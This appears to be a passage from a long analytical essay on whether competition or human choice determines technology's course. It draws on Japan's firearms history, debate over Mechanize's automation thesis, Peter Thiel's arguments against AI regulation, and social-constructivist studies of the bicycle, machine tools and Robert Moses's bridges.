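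Japan did stop keeping up with the West, however. MLIT, the Japanese ministry whose work includes tourism, notes that the matchlock remained the country's dominant firearm for more than three centuries, while newer designs gradually replaced it in the West. The shogunate had begun to restrict gun production in the seventeenth century, and scholars disagree about how much that mattered. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (2021), a blog post on Perrin's book, quotes Alexander Astroth, who argues that the shoguns deliberately ended the production and improvement of firearms, and that peace had not simply made guns irrelevant. His claim about production goes too far, because MLIT recounts that the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to the gunmaking town of Kunitomo and then opened his own gun works, which operated until the nineteenth century.

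The disagreement affects what the case can prove. If the shoguns held back better guns on purpose, Japan defied competition for two centuries and then suffered for it, which is the kind of case Dafoe was looking for. If gunsmiths stopped improving their guns because nobody was fighting, Japan had little competition to defy, and its technology stagnated as his theory would predict. Both readings are compatible with the theory, but competition overruled a choice only in the first.

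The process began before Perry arrived. The historian Toru Hoya of the University of Tokyo describes a second introduction of firearms to Japan. He traces it to the adoption of Western gunnery after the Opium War of 1839–42, in which Britain defeated China. This supports the theory that competition forces technology's course, because some Japanese were evidently learning from another country's defeat.

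The new weapons were far better. In one trial that Hoya cites, twenty men fired ten shots each at a large target 400 yards away. They hit it with 4.5 percent of their shots using the older type of musket and 52.5 percent using Minié rifles. In 1865 the lord of Satsuma watched a contest at 200 yards between masters of the matchlock and an eleven-year-old boy with an American breech-loader. The masters mostly missed, and their few hits left faint white marks on the metal target, while the boy's bullets went halfway into it.

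Satsuma was one of the domains whose armies brought down the shogunate in 1868–9. The new government introduced conscription in 1873, which ended the samurai's special place in war, and in 1876 it restricted the wearing of swords to soldiers, police and other authorised people on duty. Competition changed weapons faster than it changed some customs. Hoya quotes diaries from 1868 in which men armed with modern rifles still cut off their enemies' heads as trophies.

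China had faced the same Western powers earlier, and its government failed to modernise. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, compare the two countries and argue that states differ in their ability to adopt their rivals' best practices. Dafoe's theory allows for this, since a society that does not adapt loses resources to those that do. But the theory then predicts only which technologies will dominate the world, not what any one country will do about them.

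### How far behind is too far?

A rival's advantage may be dangerous or merely annoying, depending on its size. Suppose that two economies start out equal, and that one grows at a yearly rate *g* and the other at a lower rate *h*. After *t* years the first is larger by a factor of

((1 + g)/(1 + h))^t

| Yearly growth | Ratio of their sizes after 10 years | Years until one is twice as large |
|---|---|---|
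| 2.5% and 2% | 1.05 | 142 |
| 4% and 2% | 1.2 | 36 |
| 20% and 2% | 5.1 | 4.3 |

If two economies start at the same size and one grows 4 percent a year while the other grows 2 percent, the faster one is about twice as large after 35 years. That is a serious gap, but voters and governments have decades to notice it and change their minds. At 20 percent against 2, the faster economy is about five times as large after ten years. If each country had been spending 2 percent of its output on its armed forces, the slower one would now have to spend about 10 percent to match the other. No large economy has ever grown 20 percent a year for a decade, but machines that could do nearly all human work might make it possible.

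The arithmetic overstates the danger in some cases. A country with a reliable nuclear deterrent is hard to invade even if its rival is five times richer. Latecomers can also copy the leader. A country that waited three years and then matched the leader's 20 percent growth would remain about 39 percent smaller, but it could narrow the gap by imitating faster than the leader invented, as Meiji Japan did.

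Small advantages therefore put little pressure on a society to adopt a technology. If a technology added half a percentage point to annual growth, a society could turn it down for a century and still have a respectable economy. Geography can shelter a society from larger advantages, as the sea protected Japan until others built better ships. Wiblin suggested that Japan could safely fall so far behind only because it was an island, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have felt the threat much sooner.

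Competition also puts less pressure on rivals when they agree on a limit and can check that the others are keeping to it, because each can then hold back without fearing that it will be the only one. Such agreements are hardest to maintain when cheating is easy to hide and the cheater gains a lot, so they may be hardest to maintain for the technologies that most need a limit.

A dominant power can hold back without any agreement, and it can end competition among those below it, as Enomoto's account of Japan shows. Before unification, villages fought one another over land and water and had to defend themselves against plunderers. Hideyoshi Toyotomi, who unified the country in the late sixteenth century, had such disputes settled in court. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to kill everyone in any village that used weapons in a dispute. Villagers still owned guns, but they had less need to carry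 weapons once they could leave their security to their lords. This peace lasted a long time, though it rested on the shogunate's threat.

Dafoe's theory should therefore work best when a technology gives states a large and rapid advantage, and those states face strong rivals with no barrier between them and no agreement they can enforce. Many people now think AI fits this description.

### "The future of AI is already written"

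Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil work at Mechanize, a company dedicated to automating the entire economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and reject the common picture of it as a captain choosing a ship's course. People can put barriers in the stream's way, but it will reach the valley floor. They argue that whatever anyone chooses now, humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order".

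Barnett and colleagues begin with what players of strategy games call the technology tree, in which each invention depends on earlier ones. They argue that people discover this tree rather than design it. Like Heilbroner, they cite independent inventions, but they also point to civilisations that developed similarly without contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a society that had been separate from his own for more than 10,000 years. Both societies had irrigation, rectangular street grids, the number zero, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

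They think a society can easily refuse a technology if a substitute works about as well, which is why the United States could nearly give up building nuclear power stations and burn coal and gas instead. Refusing is much harder if nothing else can do what the technology does, as with nuclear weapons. Their examples of failed control include the Catholic monarchies' attempts to censor the printing press and Britain's early nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a built-in back door, but gave up within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

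These examples show that existing technology is hard to contain, but they are weaker evidence about technology that nobody has built. Britain's rivals could smuggle out drawings of a working machine. There is nothing to smuggle if every country capable of making the first one has held back.

AI is their main case. Barnett and colleagues argue that competition will favor systems that replace workers, though many people hope for ones that only help them. Their example is cleaning a room. A vacuum cleaner or robotic arm makes a human cleaner more productive, but someone still has to be there. With robots that need no supervision, a company could clean a thousand rooms at once without employing anybody. They say the same reasoning applies to nearly every job, so firms that automate fully will beat those that do not, and a country that rejects AI "will quickly fall far behind the rest of the world".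 They conclude that people can only hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

### Replies to the essay

In *Technocalvinism*, the technology founder Luke Drago accuses them of changing their thesis halfway through. They start by claiming that technologies appear almost spontaneously once conditions are right, but when they discuss attempts at control, they defend this only for technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago adds that the narrower thesis is unfalsifiable. If people adopt a technology, its advantage must have been decisive, and if they decline one, as with human cloning, the advantage must have been too small or too slow.

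He is right about the shift. Barnett and colleagues could answer the second charge by stating in advance how large and rapid an advantage must be to force adoption. They might predict, for example, that if firms in several rival countries could replace most office workers at a tenth of the cost, at least one country would let them do so within twenty years. If none did, the thesis would be false. The essay contains no such prediction, so the charge still holds for now.

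Drago's best historical example is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only as pack animals. A defender of Dafoe's theory can reply that none of the Aztecs' rivals had carts either, so the Aztecs faced no competitive pressure to build them. This reply defends the argument from competition, but the example still counts against the claim that an efficient solution appears as soon as a society is capable of it.

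Drago also doubts that full automation will outcompete everything else. He expects people who fear for their jobs to pay for tools that keep them employable, and he thinks having so many individual customers will help developers improve these tools faster than systems sold to companies. He admits that most of this is speculative, and he has a commercial interest in it because his company makes AI models that work for individual users. He was also writing in 2025, when he could still describe AI agents as stumbling. Agents can now do a day's programming or more without help, so tools that depend on a human have lost much of their advantage over agents. His stronger example is renewable energy, which governments sustained with subsidies until it could compete with fossil fuels.

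He finds it odd that people who think automation is inevitable are also hiring engineers to bring it about. Barnett and colleagues answer that automation will come anyway, but that it is better to have it, and the medicines it could produce, sooner. This answer is consistent, but it implies that human effort can change the date. If a few engineers can bring automation forward, governments can probably delay it, and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge in the essay that "delaying or regulating" a technology may be possible.

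*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, uses the comparison of technology to a stream against those who make it. Much of the world's water is not on the valley floor, and some of it has been ice for over a million years. Similarly, the Amish still live without much of modern technology. How an outcome comes about also matters, even when the outcome itself is likely. Britain was probably going to lose its empire in any case, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died.

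Barnett and colleagues also take humanity's present ability to coordinate for granted. That ability can grow, and a civilisation able to act together could choose its path through the technology tree. Japan's villages, for example, acquired a common authority they had previously lacked. AI might help too. Dafoe mentions an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers had a language model draft statements on political questions that people with different views could accept, and it did better than the humans hired for the same job. He is less sure that AIs will cooperate with one another, since their goals may be stranger and harder to read than human ones. The main difficulty is time, because Japan became one country only after a century of civil war, and states may have much less time than that to agree about AI.

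Dafoe does not share the essay's fatalism. He left academic life to advise the heads of DeepMind because he believes that at critical moments much depends on the ideas and character of a few people. He sees his theory as a guide for those who want to change the course of events. He thinks they should learn where competition will cancel out their efforts, and work where the effect will last.

### What competition rewards

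Even if competition fixes technology's course, it selects for whatever wins, and that need not make people free or safe. Farming, which Dafoe mentions, is an example. The evidence suggests that the typical person's health and welfare fell after the agricultural revolution and did not recover for thousands of years, yet farming societies spread, presumably because they could feed more people and raise larger armies. The Meiji reforms abolished the privileges of the samurai and kept Japan independent, but they also conscripted farmers' sons and gave the country the means to conquer its neighbours.

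Competition can make every side less safe. In past crises, leaders usually had days or weeks to decide whether to escalate. Wiblin worries that if armies hand such decisions to AI, the whole exchange could be over in minutes. A state might still hand them over for fear of reacting more slowly than its enemy, although both would be safer if neither did.

Barnett and colleagues need a separate argument that full automation would be good, which they make in two paragraphs. They predict great abundance, cures that could extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. All this may be technically possible, but they do not explain why people who no longer earned wages would receive any of it. In an article from earlier in 2025, which Drago quotes, Barnett put the chance that AI would push wages below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. People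 could still live on investments, welfare or charity. Mechanize argued in a later post that they would, because rich countries already redistribute a great deal of income even though the wealthy would prefer otherwise.

Those countries, however, redistribute income among citizens whose work they need. Drago compares a fully automated state to one that lives on oil revenue. Qatar looks after its citizens, but in most such countries the rulers grow rich and invest little in anyone else, since they can collect their revenue without an educated or contented population. *Water Above the Ocean*, which takes a technodeterminist view, raises the same fear and for that reason treats determinism as grounds for alarm. Competition may well have favoured free societies while governments depended on skilled workers and willing soldiers. If machines replaced both, a government could stop listening to its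 people without becoming poorer or weaker than its rivals.

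## Thiel's case for an open future and a race against politics

Peter Thiel denies that competition, or anything else, has settled technology's course. He co-founded PayPal, an online payments company, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses, and he was the first outside investor in Facebook. He thinks the future depends on what particular people choose to build, and that it could be far more or far less free than the present. He has much less faith in the choices people make together through democratic government.

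### The 2009 essay

Thiel set out this view in *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), an essay for the online journal Cato Unbound. He still called himself a libertarian and opposed "confiscatory taxes" and "totalitarian collectives". But he had changed his mind about how to resist them, and wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible."

He reached this conclusion through disappointment. As a student he founded a newspaper that helped to undo Stanford's speech codes, but he came to think that it had mostly reached people who already agreed with it. He blamed the 2008 financial crisis on too much debt and on a government that insured people against their own risks, and he saw the government responding with more debt and intervention. He wrote that the last American depression without massive intervention was the short one of 1920–21, and that since then the number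 of people on welfare had grown and women had gained the vote. He called welfare recipients and women "notoriously tough for libertarians" and concluded that "capitalist democracy" had become an oxymoron.

Thiel's remark about women drew the most intense response. In a clarification, he called it a commonplace observation about voting patterns. He wrote that it was absurd to suggest that anyone would take away women's votes or that doing so would solve the country's problems. He also wrote that no class of people should lose the vote, but that he had "little hope that voting will make things better".

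In his clarification, Thiel disowned any plan to take the vote away from women, but he did not withdraw the historical claim, which is weak. Germany introduced compulsory health insurance in 1883 and Britain in 1911, before women in either country could vote in national elections. The American boom of the 1920s, which Thiel admires, came just after women won the vote nationwide.

Thiel's claim that freedom and democracy conflict depends on what freedom means. He mainly means freedom from the state, especially in economic life, so on this view a majority that votes for high taxes makes people less free. If freedom also includes having a say in how one is governed, giving up democracy would destroy part of what he wants to protect.

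Thiel concluded that libertarians should look for "an escape from politics in all its forms". Since he saw no truly free places left in the world, he hoped that technology would create some, and he named three frontiers:

- *Cyberspace.* PayPal's founders had wanted to create a world currency beyond any government's control, and companies like Facebook let people form communities across borders. He admitted that an escape into virtual worlds might be "more imaginary than real".
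- *Outer space.* It has unlimited room, but rockets had improved only modestly since the 1960s. He expected no libertarian future there before the second half of the century.
- *Seasteading*, or settling the oceans. He considered this less certain than the internet but much more realistic than space travel, and thought it might soon be affordable.

Thiel warned readers against technological utopianism, denying that technology has "a momentum or will of its own". He instead described a "deadly race between politics and technology" that might be very close. He did not say what would count as winning, but presumably inventors have to open new spaces for freedom before governments close the old ones. Politics therefore matters a great deal in his account, but mostly as a threat.

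Thiel also thought individuals counted for more in technology than in politics. He wrote that the fate of the world might depend on "a single person who builds or propagates the machinery of freedom". This is partly plausible, because a founder needs to persuade only a few colleagues and investors, while a reformer may need millions of voters. But individuals can be decisive in politics too. Mikhail Gorbachev's refusal to send troops into Eastern Europe in 1989 probably did more for freedom than any start-up has.

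Thiel was responding to Patri Friedman, founder of the Seasteading Institute, who argued that libertarians should build working examples of free societies instead of campaigning. The journalist Brian Doherty replied in the same issue that activism had brought real but gradual gains. He added that seasteading would also need some activism, because somebody has to persuade many people to try it.

### Popcorn and stagnation

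In a March 2015 interview, *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Thiel what number would show someone waking from a long nap that the slowdown in technological progress was over. Thiel rejected the premise because he did not think the future was a fixed thing that simply exists. He criticised Kurzweil for a vision in which people need only "sit back, eat popcorn, and watch the movie of the future unfold". He said the stagnation would never end if everybody took a nap.

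This objection is unfair to Kurzweil, who told his readers to work hard at applying technology to human values. It is a better objection to the law of accelerating returns, which predicts a smooth curve whatever any one person does. A defender of the law could reply that competition keeps enough people working, because if one engineer stops, a rival will do the work instead. To answer this, Thiel needs evidence that whole fields can stall, and he thinks the past half-century provides it.

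Thiel's *stagnation thesis* is that since the 1970s progress has been rapid in bits (computers and software) but slow in atoms (physical things such as aircraft, energy and medicines). He gave Cowen two main explanations. One was regulation. Someone could start a software company for perhaps $100,000, but getting a new drug past the American regulator cost about a billion dollars. The other was discouragement. Sensible parents no longer urged their children to study nuclear engineering, so the field lost the people who might have revived it, while software's successes attracted more talent.

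If Thiel is right, laws and morale have helped decide which technologies advance, which casts doubt on the claim about technology's course. But physical technologies may also have slowed because they are harder to improve. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003. American rules against sonic booms limited its routes, but it also burned a great deal of fuel. Some physical technologies have kept improving. The price of solar panels has fallen by more than 99 percent since the mid-1970s, helped considerably by government subsidies.

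Thiel's forecasts about computing were poor. He told Cowen that AI felt "slightly overhyped". In a 2019 talk that Mind Matters released as *COSM Speaker Peter Thiel*, he worried that progress was slowing even in computing. AI then advanced very quickly. In an October interview for the Hoover Institution (2024), Thiel said that ChatGPT had passed the Turing test and compared AI's importance to that of the internet in the late 1990s.

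Thiel connects progress to people's attitudes towards the future in *Zero to One* (2014), a book on start-ups that he wrote with Blake Masters. He calls an attitude *definite* if people have a specific idea of what is coming and plan for it. Fisher (2018) explains in *Summary of 'Zero to One', Chapter 6* that the book assigns each of the four possible attitudes to a society.

| Attitude | What people expect and do | Thiel's example |
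|---|---|---|
| Definite optimism | A better future, which they plan and build | The West until the 1960s |
| Indefinite optimism | A better future of some unknown kind, so they keep their options open | The United States since then |
| Definite pessimism | A worse future they can foresee, so they save and prepare | China |
| Indefinite pessimism | A worse future of some unknown kind, so they enjoy the present | Europe |

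Technological utopians are indefinite optimists, because they expect a better world without planning one. Kurzweil fits Thiel's scheme awkwardly, because he predicts the future to the year but leaves the planning to thousands of competing firms.

Guy Patrick Cunningham, reviewing the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, quotes Thiel's central question: "How can the future get better if no one plans for it?" Economists can answer that markets often improve things through many small plans that nobody coordinates. Thiel's point is stronger for projects that pay off only when someone coordinates many parts. But the best-known such projects, including the atomic bomb and the Moon landings, were government programmes. Thiel told Cowen that the American government could no longer manage anything similar, and that if Einstein wrote to the president today, nobody in the White House would notice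 the letter. He hoped companies like SpaceX and Tesla could take over, though he conceded that a well-functioning government might do more.

### What happened at the three frontiers

PayPal succeeded as a company but did not create a new currency. Thiel had said that a digital wallet could bring "the erosion of the nation-state", according to a profile in The New Yorker. In 2007 he still believed PayPal had contributed to this, because a government would find it harder to devalue its currency if people could easily move their money into another. When his interviewer in Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* pointed out that Argentina had recently devalued its currency, Thiel replied that few Argentines used PayPal. Its customers still mostly send one another dollars, euros and other state currencies, and the company operates under licences from the governments whose control of money he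 had hoped to end.

Bitcoin, which appeared three months before Thiel's essay, comes much closer to his idea, since no government or company issues it. But governments license the exchanges where most people buy it. Many of the digital tokens people use for payments are promises to pay dollars. A 2025 US law requires their issuers to hold dollars, short-term government debt or similar assets in reserve, and the issuers that hold this debt have become a new group of lenders to the US government.

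Seasteading has gone worse, and seasteaders have yet to found a self-governing community. Thiel gave money to the Seasteading Institute (Cavanaugh, 2011). In 2017 the institute signed an agreement with French Polynesia to explore a floating settlement there, but some residents objected and the government did not go ahead. In 2019 a couple tried living in a floating cabin off Phuket, in what they believed were international waters. The Thai navy accused them of threatening the country's sovereignty, an offence that can carry the death penalty, and towed the cabin away. Both projects depended on a government allowing them.

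Rockets have improved far more. SpaceX, founded by Thiel's former PayPal colleague Elon Musk, learned to land and reuse its boosters, which made reaching orbit much cheaper. But it needed public money to get that far. In December 2008, when SpaceX had reached orbit only once and was close to bankruptcy, NASA awarded it a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station. Cheaper rockets also haven't taken anyone beyond the reach of the state. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, governments are responsible for what their companies do in space and must supervise them.

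Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* mocks Musk and Thiel for seeing themselves as lonely heroes who carry an ungrateful world. This is only partly fair in the case of SpaceX. Established companies had not developed reusable boosters like SpaceX's, and without Musk they might have arrived many years later. But they might also have arrived later if NASA officials had not decided to buy flights from new private firms. Individual and political choices both affected the date, which counts against determinism and also against Thiel's preference for individual choices over political ones.

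### Whose agency, and whose freedom?

In *Zero to One*, Thiel writes that individuals, not governments, were to control PayPal's currency. Cunningham asks which individuals he meant. Bitcoin has no central authority, but PayPal was a business, so a successful PayPal currency would have given Thiel, his partners and their investors enormous power over other people's money. Thiel also praises monopolies, arguing that only firms with secure profits can afford long-term research. Cunningham infers that monopolies would then do society's planning and everyone else would have no say. The only check on them he finds in the book is that another start-up might one day displace them.

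This exposes a gap in Thiel's idea of freedom. A person who leaves a state for a privately owned platform or a floating city still lives under somebody's rules, and may have no vote on them. Escape also favours people who can afford it. Friedman answers that those who stay behind benefit too, because governments that can lose residents to better places will have to improve. That could happen if everybody could afford to leave, but if only rich people could, governments would have a reason to please them and might neglect the rest.

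Thiel has conceded part of the case for collective action. He told the philosopher James K. A. Smith that he was "not technologically utopian" and preferred to work through individuals and small companies because larger numbers of people were too hard to coordinate. Smith objected that even an imaginative individual depends on communities and inherited ideas. Thiel answered that Smith might be right and that small-scale efforts might not be enough.

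His career suggests the same thing. He supported Donald Trump's campaign and paid for much of J. D. Vance's run for the Senate, and Palantir has worked for the Trump administration, as PBS News reported in *Peter Thiel brings his lectures on the Antichrist to the Vatican's doorstep* (2026). In an undated interview, Big Think's *Why Peter Thiel is a Libertarian*, he said that "the politics matter". This does not refute the 2009 essay, since a person may fight in politics while hoping to escape it, but the millions of dollars he has spent on politics make it hard to believe that he thinks it is futile.

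### Crypto, AI and world government

In the 2019 talk, Thiel argued that some technologies favour particular kinds of politics. He said that people in 1969 expected computers to concentrate power in a few large companies and governments, that by 1999 they expected the internet to disperse it, and that by 2019 they again expected concentration. He then offered the slogan that if cryptocurrency is libertarian, "then AI is communist". He meant that AI lets a central authority know more about people than they know about themselves, and he noted that China's government liked AI and disliked crypto.

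This view is mildly deterministic about society, though Thiel added that technology was a matter of "human agency" and that nothing was set in stone. His own account of past forecasts is a reason for caution, since people drew opposite political lessons from computers within thirty years. People can also use Bitcoin and AI against their supposed political tendencies. Police trace criminals through Bitcoin's public ledger, and anyone with a good enough computer can run some AI models privately.

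Thiel has made a version of his recent case against AI regulation since at least 2007, despite this fear of AI. When Reason asked him that year about Bill Joy's proposal to relinquish dangerous technologies, he called it "not even wrong". He said that if virtuous people gave the technologies up, evil people would develop them, and that only "a totalitarian world-state" could stop everyone. He wanted free countries to "hit the accelerator really hard". He was also an early funder of the Singularity Institute, which worked on making advanced AI friendly to humans and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

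By 2024 Thiel was presenting world government as a danger in itself. He told the Hoover Institution that effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement includes many people worried about AI, were winning the argument in Silicon Valley about its dangers. He wanted to add totalitarian world government to their list of existential risks, alongside nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI weapons. He said that people who feared those other risks implicitly relied on a world state to control them, and that nobody could undo such a state once it existed.

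Thiel put the idea in religious terms in a 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who gains power before the end of the world. Thiel claimed that such a figure would rise by stoking fear of AI, environmental disaster and nuclear weapons, as d'Ancona reports in *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*. Thiel and Sam Wolfe developed the claim in the religious journal *First Things* in July 2026. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they described the Antichrist as a well-meaning administrator who promises peace and safety. In their account, AI safety researchers and climate activists unwittingly help him.

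Thiel repeated the argument that autumn in four closed lectures in Nashville, on consecutive Mondays from 28 September. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) describes recordings of the first two that Politico obtained. Thiel presented efforts to restrain AI as a path to centralised control, accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of exploiting AI's unpopularity, and said that effective altruism had "brainwashed" many of the people working on AI. This put him at odds with the heads of several AI companies, who had just called for slower development.

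Without the theology, his argument has four steps:

1. To stop dangerous AI, a rule would have to bind every country.
2. Only a powerful world government could enforce such a rule.
3. That government would probably become totalitarian, and no outside power could remove it.
4. Fear of AI could therefore bring about a catastrophe as bad as the one people wanted to prevent.

The third step deserves serious consideration even from people who dislike Thiel's other views. Totalitarian governments killed tens of millions of their own subjects in the twentieth century. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union had to compete with richer and freer countries that its citizens could hear about. A world government would face no foreign rivals, and its opponents would have nowhere to flee.

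The second step is much weaker. Under a 1987 treaty, governments phased out nearly all the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer without giving up their separate governments. AI would be harder to control, because a country that cheated could gain more. Even so, a permanent worldwide ban with intrusive policing is very different from a law that requires one country's companies to submit to outside audits. Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's theory puts measures like audit laws under the same suspicion as a worldwide ban, and that nobody can discuss a regulation in good faith after classing its supporters as servants of the Antichrist. He also notes how well the theory suits Thiel's investments, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but does not make it false.

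Thiel also objects to regulation because he thinks it slows growth. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reconstructs his reasoning: stagnation leads people to fight over limited resources, and AI is the only likely source of growth in the near future, so people should accept more risk from it. Thiel had told Smith that representative democracy may not work without growth, because politicians compromise more easily when there is more to share out.

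Even if one accepts all this, the size of each risk matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 5 percent but raise the chance of a permanent world tyranny from 1 to 3 percent. If the two outcomes are equally bad and cannot both happen, the treaty lowers the total risk from 11 to 8 percent. If it raised the chance of tyranny to 8 percent instead, the total would rise to 13 percent. Thiel admits that such probabilities are hard to measure, so he cannot show that regulation is the greater danger. Nor can he show this by arguing that tyranny would be irreversible, since human extinction would be at least as permanent.

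Thiel's fear of concentrated power is also hard to reconcile with some of his other views and work. Hammond (2021) quotes an earlier essay in which Thiel recommended Echelon, "the secret coordination of the world's intelligence services", as the way to a worldwide American peace. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, points out that Thiel has the technology to help a state watch its citizens. And if AI favours central control, as Thiel argued in 2019, a government or company could use unregulated AI to build the kind of regime he fears without any treaty or world government.

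## The case that institutions and markets choose technology's direction

Thiel's account of stagnation implies that regulators, and even parents, help decide which technologies advance. Many sociologists, historians and economists go further, arguing that several workable technologies are usually available and that the people who fund, buy, govern and work with machines choose which ones are developed. The sociologists and historians rely mainly on close studies of single inventions, while the economists have a theory of which inventions are profitable and some statistics to test it.

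### The bicycle

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) gave social constructivism its method and its best-known example. They borrowed a rule from sociologists of science, who look for the same kinds of causes behind true and false beliefs, such as the belief in X-rays, which exist, and in N-rays, which do not. Applied to machines, the rule means that one cannot explain a design's success simply by saying it worked best, since people may disagree about what counts as working.

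In the 1870s the fashionable bicycle had pedals fixed to a huge front wheel. Athletic young men enjoyed its speed and danger, but many women and older men saw a machine that threw its riders over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker call such disagreement *interpretative flexibility*. It ends in *closure*, when the groups that matter consider their problems solved. According to Rosen, in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, closure took nineteen years. It produced the modern design of low wheels, a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres. The decisive groups were women, elderly men and racing cyclists.

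The air tyre won because it was faster, although its inventor, John Dunlop, had wanted to reduce vibration. *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes, recounts that few people liked the tyre, which was ugly and hard to engineer, and that the sporting cyclists who adopted it for speed did not mind vibration.

A determinist can accept all of this. With pedals fixed to a wheel 1.5 metres across, one turn of the pedals moves the bicycle 4.7 metres. A chain geared at two to one gets 4.4 metres from a wheel less than half that size. Once makers could produce good chains, riders no longer needed the big wheel, and races tested the tyres fairly objectively. Different groups might have arrived at the modern bicycle earlier or later, but it is hard to name a rival design that would have beaten it. Dafoe's complaint that close-up studies miss long trends applies here too.

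### Two ways to automate a machine tool

*Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) describes a better case, because engineers built two different systems for automating machine tools and both worked. Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into parts. In the 1940s skilled machinists still guided them by hand, and engineers wanted to automate them without losing their versatility.

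General Electric and a smaller firm, Gisholt, developed *record-playback* in 1946 and 1947. A magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements while a machinist made one part, then guided the machine to make identical copies. In *numerical control*, a programmer instead turned the engineering drawing into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions, so the machinist no longer supplied the knowledge of how to make the part. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades, sold this idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and engineers at MIT demonstrated a working machine three years later.

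Numerical control won out over record-playback, which never really reached the market. Noble gives several reasons, some of them purely technical. The air force wanted complex aircraft parts that required cutting along four or five axes, which record-playback could not do. Numerical control also promised larger savings on templates and other tooling. The air force also spent at least $62 million on the technology over ten years. In 1955 it agreed to pay for more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories, when the only complete one was in the MIT laboratory.

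Noble gives most weight to another reason, managers' wish to control their workers. Machinists who set the pace of their machines could also slow them down, and General Electric had just been through the biggest strike in its history. One person who saw a demonstration of record-playback asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do." An engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that numerical control put the process firmly in management's hands, and asked why managers shouldn't have that control. Noble also asked two managers in Connecticut why machinists could not write the simpler programs themselves. They raised technical objections, gave them up one by one, and then admitted that they did not want machinists to write the programs.

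These interviews show that managers valued control, but not that it decided their choice of machine. A company that cared only about cost might also have bought the machine the air force was subsidising. The evidence for political choice is stronger, since a single government customer created the market and set the specifications. That customer also pushed the industry to adopt a programming language so demanding that small firms struggled to use it.

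The choice did not settle who would hold power in the workshop either. In the *New York Review of Books*, the journalist James Fallows admired the history in Noble's later book on the subject but thought Noble overstated how far automation degrades work. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die company, wrote there that the big aerospace plants had fewer than 10 percent of the installed machines, and that numerical control made work more skilled in small shops like his. The idea behind record-playback also survived. From the late 1960s, factories taught painting robots by leading them through the movements by hand.

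### Bridges and software

Winner (1980) argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that a design can settle a political dispute, as a law might. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago and used them to replace the skilled men who had organised a union. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, as a theory of competition would predict, but by then the union was gone.

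Institutions can steer technology to favour one group without anyone planning it. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the end of the 1970s. Winner blamed a research system that had long favoured large farms, not a plot. Farmworkers' lawyers sued the university for spending tax money on this research.

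The evidence for Winner's most famous example is weaker. Robert Moses, who built New York's parks and highways, put about 200 low bridges over the parkways on Long Island. Winner wrote that Moses wanted to stop buses from bringing poor and black people to his park at Jones Beach. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to two interviews in Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. He pointed out that nearly all American parkways already banned buses and trucks, and that visitors could reach the beach by other roads. City Journal's *A Bridge Too Far* adds that in 1937 a bus company ran several daily services there from Queens.

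Later measurements partly support Caro's account. History News Network's *Fact Check* reports that the planning historian Thomas Campanella compared 20 of the original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period and found Moses's substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives an eastbound average of 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, against the twelve feet that Winner gives for a bus. This is consistent with a deliberate barrier but does not prove one, since the landscape architect in charge of the designs attributed the low height to cost. The ban already kept buses off the road, so the bridges could at most have made it harder to reverse, although that is a real form of power. Winner (2020), in *The whale and the reactor*, says that whatever one thinks of the bridges, they can prompt people to look for other cases.

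Lessig (2000), a law professor, argued in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* that computer code regulates people much as law does, by making some actions easy and others impossible. The internet's basic protocols move data without identifying the sender or examining the content, which made censorship difficult. Lessig thought nothing was more dangerous to liberty online than the common belief that the internet was therefore free by nature, which he called "this faith in freedom guaranteed by the code". He argued that companies could add new layers that identified users and rated content, and that governments could help them.

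An identity check can let an adult prove her age to a website without revealing anything else, or it can hand over everything on her certificate, including her name and address. Both designs work, but programmers will build the private one only if customers or the law give them a reason to. In 2024 the European Union gave them a legal reason by requiring member states to offer digital identity wallets that let people disclose one fact at a time.

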